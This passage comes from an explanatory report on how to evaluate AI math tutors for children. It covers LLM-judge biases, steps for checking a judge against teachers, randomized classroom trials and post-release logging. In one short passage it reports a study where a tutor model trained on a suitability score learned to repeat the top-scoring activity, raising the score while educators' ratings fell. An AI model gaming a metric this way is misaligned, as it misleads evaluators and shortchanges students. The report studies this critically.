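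KMP-Bench's judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agrees with human annotators at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues checked it on 300 replies by three strong tutors. Two annotators independently compared each reply with its reference, without knowing which was which, and a fifth annotator settled their disagreements. Gemini's verdicts of win, tie or loss matched the final human verdicts on 89.8 percent of criteria. The rate was 87.1 percent for replies by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 92.5 percent for those by DeepSeek-V3.

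People and Gemini both gave the three tutors wins on about 60 to 77 percent of criteria. If ties and losses count as one class, these published win rates allow a rough estimate of kappa, between 0.65 and 0.8 depending on the tutor. So Gemini is much more like Judge B than Judge A. But this estimate averages over all the criteria, so Gemini could still be no better than chance on one of them.

To interpret the 89.8 percent properly, readers would need:

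- a table for each criterion showing how often people and Gemini chose win, tie and loss, from which anyone could calculate kappa
- the annotators' agreement with each other before the fifth one stepped in, since 90 percent is excellent if people agree 88 percent of the time and less impressive if they agree 98 percent of the time
- separate results for each teaching principle and grade band, because a judge may handle eighth-grade algebra well and replies to first graders badly
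- the same check on weak tutors, whose faults may be of a different kind
- ratings by teachers instead of computer science students

High agreement with human graders also doesn't guarantee the same ranking. On the 300 replies, people gave Claude a slightly higher combined score than DeepSeek (76.7 against 76.1), while Gemini scored DeepSeek higher (75.2 against 74.1). Both gaps could be due to chance, so neither ranking is a good reason for a school to buy one tutor over the other.

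### Biases to test for

*Elmes* (2026), a system for writing educational rubrics automatically, cites research showing that LLM judges favor longer answers, their own output, and, when comparing two answers, the one in a particular position. An evaluator can test for these and other biases by changing something that shouldn't affect the grade and checking whether the grade changes.

| Possible bias | What to change | What a fair judge does |
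|---|---|---|
| Length | Add "Fractions come up in lots of places" to a reply | Gives the same grade or a lower one |
| Fluency | Correct the grammar of a clumsy but clear reply | Gives the same grade for the mathematics and the guidance |
| Position | Swap the order of two replies | Prefers the same reply |
| Own model family | Add a judge from another company and blind teacher ratings | Is no more generous than they are to its own family |
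| Stated diagnosis | Tell the judge that the child who wrote 2/5 "forgot to change the numerators" | Still gives credit to a reply about the added denominators |

Language models may be better at judging whether a tutor's reply is caring than whether it is useful. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with math tutoring experience rated replies that a language model had also scored. The rank correlation between the model's scores and theirs was 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but 0.54 for how useful it was. A rank correlation measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of the replies. A model that rated every reply two points too high could still have a perfect correlation, so it can't support a claim such as "80 percent of our tutor's replies are good".

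Correct steps can also mislead a judge. In one dialogue from Lee and colleagues, the judge credited a student with understanding because the student applied a calculus formula correctly, but the human annotators saw that the student still hadn't learned when to use it. A judge could similarly overrate a tutor that explains common denominators perfectly to a child whose real problem was misreading the question.

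Favoritism toward a model's own family is hard to prove. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, for example, GPT-5 gave its own replies high marks for accuracy, but those marks may be deserved. In L2-Bench, three models graded replies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with people more closely than Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 4.5 did. The Claude models may have graded a related model too generously, or DeepSeek may just be the better judge. Using a judge from a different family is a sensible precaution in either case.

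Evaluators often give the judge a diagnosis to help it grade. For example, the scorer in TutorMoments receives the teachers' view of what each moment called for. Supplying a diagnosis is risky because a judge that relies on a wrong one will reward tutors for repeating it.

### When the judge makes the tutor's mistake

A judge can't properly grade a reply to a child's work if it can't tell whether the work is right. If a tutor accepts a false rule from a child and the judge also treats the rule as correct, the judge will rate the reply as accurate and encouraging. Rewriting the rubric won't help, because the judge is already following the criteria but has the mathematics wrong.

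Such an error can even go uncounted. The judge in *EduFair-Bench* first decides whether the student's last message contains a mistake, and two of the benchmark's measures apply only if it finds one. If the tutor and the judge both miss the mistake, the tutor's reply is left out of those two averages instead of lowering them.

For K-8 problems, a strong judge is more likely to misread a drawing or an ambiguous sentence than to make a mistake adding fractions. The hardest conversation in the BEA contest involved an ambiguous sentence. In the problem, Pat has 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies for 7 people, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". The student worked out that everyone would get 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies, but objected that these numbers aren't the same.

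Llama-3.1-405B replied that the three numbers don't have to match each other and that the student's calculation was correct. The human annotators marked this reply "no" on all four dimensions, but they marked an expert teacher's reply "yes" for mistake location. The teacher had said that everyone just had to have a share and that the answer should be 18, the total per person. Most programs disagreed with the human labels on every reply in this conversation. But Llama's explanation is true and addresses the student's confusion, so giving it credit for guidance would have been reasonable. When a program and the annotators disagree, someone should solve the problem again before deciding which was wrong.

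Giving the judge a checked solution and a list of acceptable answers prevents many shared errors. Adding a second model helps less, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Cohn and colleagues found this when three models diagnosed students' errors. The evaluator should also test the judge, like the human reviewers, on replies with known mathematical faults, such as one that accepts the wrong answer 2/5 and one that rejects the correct answer 10/12.

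### Checking a judge before relying on it

A developer or school district can check a judge in seven steps:

1. **Collect about 300 replies,** with 100 each for kindergarten to grade 2, grades 3 to 5 and grades 6 to 8. Include several tutors. For each dimension, about 30 replies in each grade band should be ones that fail it, and the evaluator can write some of these deliberately.
2. **Have two teachers of the right grades rate every reply.** They shouldn't know which tutor wrote it, what the other teacher thought or what the judge said. At two minutes per rating, this takes 20 hours in total.
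3. **Measure the teachers' disagreement before they discuss anything.** If their kappa for "good guidance" is 0.3, the definition needs work, and no judge can be shown to apply it well.
4. **Let the teachers settle their disagreements, then divide the conversations into two halves.** Use one half to write the judge's instructions and choose a model. Keep the other half for a single final test.
5. **Compare the judge with the teachers separately for each dimension and grade band.** Report kappa, the share of good replies it passes and the share of bad replies it catches. Then run the bias tests.
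6. **Send serious faults to people.** These include false mathematics, praise for a wrong answer, and anything cruel or unsafe. People should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, because a fault the judge misses will never reach them otherwise.
7. **Repeat the check when the judge model, its instructions or the tutor changes.**

*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational models, follows part of this procedure. It first measured how well people agreed on 300 replies and found an average weighted kappa of 0.856. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it is usually higher than ordinary kappa. *ELBench* then compared several judges with the human ratings and chose Qwen3.6, which reached 0.83. Because Qwen3.6 was chosen using the same 300 replies, its score on new ones may be slightly lower.

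The sample in the first step is big enough to identify a poor judge but too small to measure a good one precisely. If a judge catches 24 of 30 bad replies in a grade band, its true catch rate could be from 61 to 92 percent. A district that can afford only 100 replies should check the judge for one grade band and use it only there.

The results of the check can also correct a tutor's score. If the judge passes a share g of good replies and catches a share b of bad ones, and it passes a share q of a tutor's replies, the share that are really good is:

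p = (q + b − 1) / (g + b − 1)

For Judge B, g is 0.91 and b is 0.8. If it passes 60 percent of a new tutor's replies, the formula gives about 56 percent as the share of all that tutor's replies that are actually good. If it passes 95 percent of another tutor's replies, the formula gives more than 100 percent, which is impossible. Unless this is due to chance, the judge's error rates must be different for that tutor, so teachers need to rate some of that tutor's replies as well.

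The last step is easy to overlook because a company can update the model behind a judge without changing the model's name. If a tutor's score then rises from 80 to 86 percent, the tutor may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. To find out which, the developer can have the new judge grade the old tutor's replies and the stored replies that teachers have already rated.

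## Comparing test scores with trials on real students

A school that picks a tutor by its benchmark score assumes that tutors with higher scores teach children more. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by assigning groups of children to tutors with different benchmark scores and comparing how much each group learned. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 76 assessed teaching quality or went further, but only 10 measured whether people learned more. Just one tested transfer (success on a new problem, without help) or memory after a delay.

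### The nearest thing to a direct test

The closest study, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), tested 2,383 adults, mostly students aged 18 to 23, on practice versions of the GRE, a US exam for graduate school. Each person took a test in mathematics or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. After adjustment for first-test scores, people taught by AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and people taught by human tutors gained about 7 points more.

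The researchers also had expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and used a program to check the conversations for six teaching behaviors, such as asking the student to explain. The experts' ratings clearly separated most pairs of tutors, but the learning gains did not. Average gains for the 12 AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.755). Claude Opus models did well in the ratings, and one version of Claude Opus 4.8 also had the highest learning gain. However, students taught by Claude Opus 5 gained 12.6 points, slightly less than the 13.0 points for students taught by GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

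This doesn't prove that the ratings are useless. Each tutor had about 160 sessions, so the margin of error for the difference between two tutors is roughly 3.3 points, about half the benefit of having an AI tutor at all. A real difference of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped some low-rated tutors keep up with higher-rated ones. In the mathematics sessions, students sent more messages when replies came faster, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and students who got more problems right gained more. But the published estimates imply that this effect is tiny. Replies 10 seconds faster went with 5.2 more messages, which went with 0.27 more correct problems, which went with 0.15 points of extra gain.

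There is also some evidence that training a tutor to raise a score can make it worse. In *The learner who does not learn*, researchers defined a measure of how well a tutor's choices of activity suited the learner, then trained a model to score higher on it. On the cases they tried to improve, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but ratings from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which version they were reading, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The measure scored each activity separately, so the model learned to repeat the highest-scoring choice five times in a row. The educators judged only lesson plans, though, and no students used them.

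### LearnLM with a person checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the best-known trial of a math tutor with schoolchildren. The trial ran in May and June 2025 at five UK secondary schools, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. They worked on the Eedi platform and received help when they got the first question of a unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to written hints or live chat. The platform then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or LearnLM.

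A team of 17 expert tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted before students saw it, and could approve, edit or replace it. They approved 74.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 percent including those where they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji.

| Result after the help | Written hints | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
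| Got at least one question right in up to three tries | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row, immediate correction, is the least informative result because the student sees the same question again, and a tutor could produce a perfect score by saying which option is right. The last row is a better measure of learning because the next unit covers a new topic that builds on the old one. LearnLM's students scored 5.5 points higher on that measure than the human tutors' students, but the 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent chance that LearnLM was really better. The result is promising, but a second trial could easily find no difference.

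The tutors' edits show what students might have experienced without supervision. Tutors edited 926 drafts, and 44.3 percent of those edits adjusted the pace, mostly because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. These pace edits affected about one in nine of all drafts. One tutor described LearnLM continuing to probe an answer when the child already understood it and wanted to leave. Those questions would probably have scored well on a benchmark that rates single replies.

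The tutors found no harmful content in a later review, but they reviewed only the drafts they had edited or rewritten. They would probably have missed a false statement that someone had overlooked and approved, so the trial's count of five factual errors is best read as a minimum.

### The larger Eedi trial

In December 2026, The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* reported that an AI tutor on Eedi had matched human tutors in live help but hadn't raised scores on a standardized test. This trial was the direct successor to the one with 165 students. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, a registration by Brazão (2026), describes a larger version of the 2025 trial, with about 1,200 students at 10 UK schools, four groups and a test called Star Maths. The study in The 74 had 1,179 students, with the same four groups, number of schools and test. Eedi's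 *Launched*, which announced the trial with Google DeepMind, gave a figure of 1,525 students, so some of those it expected may not have taken part.

The students were in years 8 to 10, or roughly 12 to 15 years old. They practiced on Eedi for one class period a week, about 30 to 35 minutes, for 10 weeks. When they got a question wrong, one group received the platform's usual videos and practice, one chatted with a human tutor, and two chatted with an AI tutor whose messages a human tutor checked. In one of the AI groups, the tutor also received a summary of the student's past misconceptions and work habits. Unlike in 2025, each student got the same kind of help throughout, so the researchers could compare the groups on a test at the end.

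After tutoring of any kind, students answered a similar question correctly 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after the usual help. On Star Maths, the AI groups scored about the same as the students without tutoring, and the human tutors' students scored slightly lower. The summary of each student's history made little difference, perhaps because the tutor already had information on which misconception went with each wrong answer.

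The 74 contrasts the new result with the 66.2 and 60.7 percent from 2025, but the 2025 figures are for the first question of the next unit, while the new ones are for a similar question on the same topic. The new figures therefore don't show that LearnLM's earlier advantage in transfer has disappeared. Brazão registered a measure of transfer to the next question in a quiz, and that result would be a fairer comparison.

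The Star Maths result deserves more weight than the 56 to 58 percent because Brazão named it in advance as the main outcome. It makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Test gains are usually given in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Brazão calculated that the trial had a 99 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between the two AI groups, but only a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. The comparison with the usual help would have been about as precise if everyone had taken both tests, but only 916 students did.

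The students also had little time to improve. The ten class periods totaled five to six hours, and students chatted with a tutor only after a wrong answer. Star Maths covers much more than the few misconceptions they discussed. The comparison group was getting real help too. Eedi reports that its platform raised math scores by 0.30 standard deviations over two years in an earlier trial. Eedi also describes another trial, in which only a third of teachers were using the platform in class. The effect in that trial was smaller and could have been due to chance.

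The researchers found that tutoring by people or AI seemed to help girls and may have set boys back. This could be important, but a difference between subgroups that turns up during analysis is often due to chance. Another trial should test it before a school acts on it.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were below grade level and attended a daily math intervention class, and more than a quarter received special education. The researchers randomly assigned some students to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo available. The others continued with what their school already had, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software such as IXL or Zearn.

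Khan's *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* reports that, across both years, students assigned to Khan Academy scored about 0.06 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average student up two or three percentiles. There was no reliable effect in the first year, when schools were slow to set up accounts, and an effect of 0.08 standard deviations in the second.

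Khan prefers a third figure, 0.14, for students who stayed in the intervention class for the whole second year. About two in five students left the class during the study because they had improved. Khan describes the 0.14 both as an adjustment for full participation and as a result for the students who stayed. If it is an adjustment, it adds no evidence, since dividing 0.08 by the three-fifths who stayed gives about 0.13. If it compares only those who stayed, the two groups may no longer be alike, because the software could have affected who improved enough to leave. For a district deciding whether to buy the product, 0.08 is the safer estimate of a year's benefit for all students who receive it.

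None of these figures shows how well Khanmigo teaches because, as Khan acknowledges, students seldom used it. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the low use to students' reluctance to seek help and to a design that waited for them to ask. Khan Academy has since changed that design. Even if Khanmigo had received a perfect score on every benchmark, the Tennessee results would probably have been much the same.

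Khan also mentions an effect of 0.45 in a study of Khan Academy in India by one of the same researchers. A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, found an effect of 0.258. The size of an effect depends on what the comparison group was doing, how long the trial lasted, how closely the test matched the lessons and how much the students used the product, so these numbers don't show that Gemini teaches four times as well as Khanmigo.

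### Doing well with help and badly without it

Suppose a child correctly solves ten fraction problems with a tutor's help. The tutor may have taught the child to add fractions, or it may have done most of the adding. Evaluators can tell which happened only by seeing how the child does alone.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues compared practice with and without AI among almost a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give answers. Another used a version with teacher-written hints and instructions not to give the answer away, and a third had no AI. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the hint version scored 127 percent higher. On the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI, the plain chatbot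 group scored 17 percent lower than the group that had practiced without AI, while the hint group did about as well as that group.

A developer who looked only at practice scores would have judged both chatbots successful. The hint version more than doubled students' practice scores but produced no clear gain on the exam, so even a tutor that follows good rules about giving answers can fail to teach. GPT-4 is an old model, but any newer model that does students' work for them could have the same effect. In their wider review, Fesler and colleagues also found that gains often shrank or vanished once students had to work without AI. Barshay describes a study in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades.

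Comparisons with human tutors also vary. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, a December 2026 study of students aged 16 to 18, found that AI taught mathematics less effectively than one-to-one human tutors.

### Younger children and unsupervised tutors

The students in the Eedi and Tennessee trials were in middle or secondary school. The closest evidence for children under 11 comes from other kinds of products.

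*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading platform, one with 174 children in grades 1 to 5 and the other with 181 in grades 1 to 3. All the children had time set aside to use the platform. Some also had a human helper, who met with groups of two to five children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. In one district, the helpers were middle school students.

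Among the children without a helper, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used the platform. Average use was 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second, although the provider recommends at least 30. Children with a helper used it for one to four minutes more a week and read 71 to 80 percent more stories, but their reading scores didn't improve. *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, an article by the Stanford SCALE Initiative, quotes Robinson on whether AI tutoring works: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

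The children without helpers who used the platform tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. This is worrying because children who struggle with math may be the least likely to open a tutor that could help them.

Young children can benefit from math software when they use it regularly. The Education Endowment Foundation reports on a randomized trial of Maths-Whizz with children aged 6 to 10 in 63 English primary schools. The software's "virtual tutor" adjusts the level, pace and order of activities, but the foundation doesn't describe it as a chatbot. Children used it for an average of 32 minutes a week and made about one month's extra progress in math. This result supports regular practice at the right level, but it is weak evidence on whether a six-year-old can learn from a conversation with a language model.

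Evidence on unsupervised tutors is just as limited. In both Eedi trials, a person approved every AI message before it reached a student. Khanmigo had no such check in Tennessee, but few students talked to it much. The unsupervised chatbots in Bastani and colleagues' trial taught high school students, and those in StudentBench taught adults. No trial seems to show how much math elementary school children learn from a language model that answers them directly.

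More evidence on older children is coming. Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, told The 74 that having experts monitor every message is "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 the company began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI answers them directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong. In *Bridging the Gap*, a registered trial of Eedi for low-income middle schoolers, the AI starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the student asks for help. For now, the National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* advises schools to favor AI that supports human tutors over AI that replaces them.

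### A small trial before release

A developer can't wait years for a large trial before every release, but can run a small one in a few weeks. It is important to know what a small trial can show. If researchers assign individual students at random, the number they need in each group is roughly:

n = 16 × (1 − R²) / d²

Here d is the effect they want to detect, in standard deviations, and R² is the share of the variation in final scores that a pre-test predicts. This n gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. With R² at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 200 students per group, and detecting an effect of 0.06, like the one in Tennessee, takes over 2,200. Assigning whole classes takes many more. If classes have 25 students and 15 percent of the variation in scores is between classes, the numbers rise by a factor of 4.6 (1 + 24 × 0.15).

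A trial with 60 children per group could therefore reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 or larger, and most math software produces a smaller effect than that on a broad test. The trial can still show whether children use the tutor, whether they remember the lesson, and whether something goes badly wrong.

Suppose the tutor teaches fractions to fourth and fifth graders for four weeks. One group of students should use the tutor and the other should get fixed written hints, with the same problems and practice time for both. Otherwise the developer can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of extra practice, which is a problem in both StudentBench and the Tennessee trial. With this design, the developer can measure several things that tests of single replies miss.

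| What to measure | How to measure it | A result that should delay release |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Minutes per week for every child, counting those who never log in as zero | A third of the children have stopped by week four |
| Persistence | What the child does after a hint: tries again, asks for the answer or leaves | Most children leave after the second question |
| Learning | Ten problems like 1/2 + 1/3 the next day, without the tutor | The tutor's group does clearly worse than the hint group |
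| Memory | Similar problems three weeks later | Children are adding denominators again |
| Transfer | "You walk 1/2 mile, then 1/3 mile. Is that more than a mile?" | Children can add fractions but can't use them |
| Harm | False mathematics, distress, or a child who starts to say "I'm bad at math" | Any serious case without a known cause and a fix |

The analysis should count every child in the group they were assigned to, even children who never opened the tutor. Dropping non-users would remove many struggling children from one group and not from the other. If the two groups get the same average on the delayed test, a trial of this size rules out harm larger than about 0.25 standard deviations. That isn't very reassuring, so the developer should repeat the test with more children after release.

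Teachers can run much of a trial like this themselves. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes three four-week trials of an AI science tutor in English secondary schools. Students first took a 30-minute test. An online service then assigned them at random, so teachers couldn't choose who got the tutor. The service also checked the data teachers entered and produced the analysis. Students in the comparison group couldn't open the relevant lessons. The tutor covered topics the classes had already studied, so a poor tutor would have wasted some revision time but not students' first lessons on a topic.

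With young children, a sensible first stage is to have a person approve each of the tutor's messages, as the LearnLM trial did. The developer can record every edit and fix the common causes, such as the tutor asking too many questions. In a second stage, an adult watches the sessions but no longer approves the messages. If children then leave more often or learn less, the reviewers were doing part of the teaching. If children can't read well, someone should read the test aloud to them. Someone should also watch their sessions, because a chat log doesn't show a child guessing, crying or asking a friend.

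Finding rare mathematical errors requires a separate check on a much larger sample of replies. A good score on a benchmark such as TutorMoments can't replace any row of the table.

### Logs and incident reports after release

Once a tutor is in use, its logs can show problems that a four-week trial was too short to reveal. For each session, the developer should record the child's grade, the topic, the time spent, the reply times, any requests for the answer and whether the child solved the next problem alone. The developer should also record the versions of the model, the instructions and any calculation checker, so that people can tell whether a change in the results came from an update.

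Schools need to see weekly use for every child on the class list. The main problem in Robinson and colleagues' trials of a reading platform was that most weeks, children didn't use it at all. An average per active user would have hidden this, because children spent 13 to 26 minutes on the platform in the weeks they did use it.

A child can send 30 messages just trying to get the answer, so a high message count isn't always a good sign. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* uses a more informative measure called student uptake. A language model rates from 1 to 5 whether the student engages with the tutor's question or avoids it. If a tutor asks "Which is bigger, 2/5 or 1/2?", a child who draws two bars gets a high rating, while one who replies "just tell me" gets a low one. Teachers should check a sample of these ratings, as with any automatic grader.

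Early logs may also help teachers identify students who will need more support. Stanford HAI describes research in which two to five hours of activity with a tutoring program or learning game helped predict results on an outside test months later. Such a prediction doesn't show that the program caused the result, so a developer still needs comparison groups. One fair way to create them is to release a major update to randomly chosen classes a few weeks before the rest, then give both groups the same short test without help.

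Some events need a report from a person, so teachers, parents and children should have a simple way to flag a message. A six-year-old needs a button with a picture or an adult who asks. A useful report includes the whole conversation, the product version, what the child did next and how the school responded. The developer should then search the logs for the same fault. If a tutor misread a photo and told one child that 2/5 was correct, it may have made the same mistake with others, and their teachers need to know which children to help.

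England has official standards that cover part of this work. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety expectations*, first published in 2025, a product for schools should:

- keep its filters working throughout a conversation, and adjust them to the child's age and needs
- alert a responsible adult when a child looks for harmful content or writes something that suggests the child is at risk
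- give schools reports on blocked content that staff without technical training can understand
- go through safety testing again before a new version or model reaches students

These rules apply to math tutors as much as to other chatbots, because a child who is stuck on fractions may also write about being hurt at home. But a product can follow all four rules and still teach badly, so a school can also use its contract to ask for weekly use figures, the results of the delayed test and a list of every confirmed mathematical error.

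Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, since the logs contain children's mistakes and sometimes their secrets. The National Student Support Accelerator recommends that schools have strong data agreements in place before they use any AI tutoring tool. The agreement should specify who can read the conversations, how long the company keeps them and whether it may train models on them. The company can store names separately from conversations, as long as a designated person at the school can still reconnect them when a child is in danger or has learned something false.
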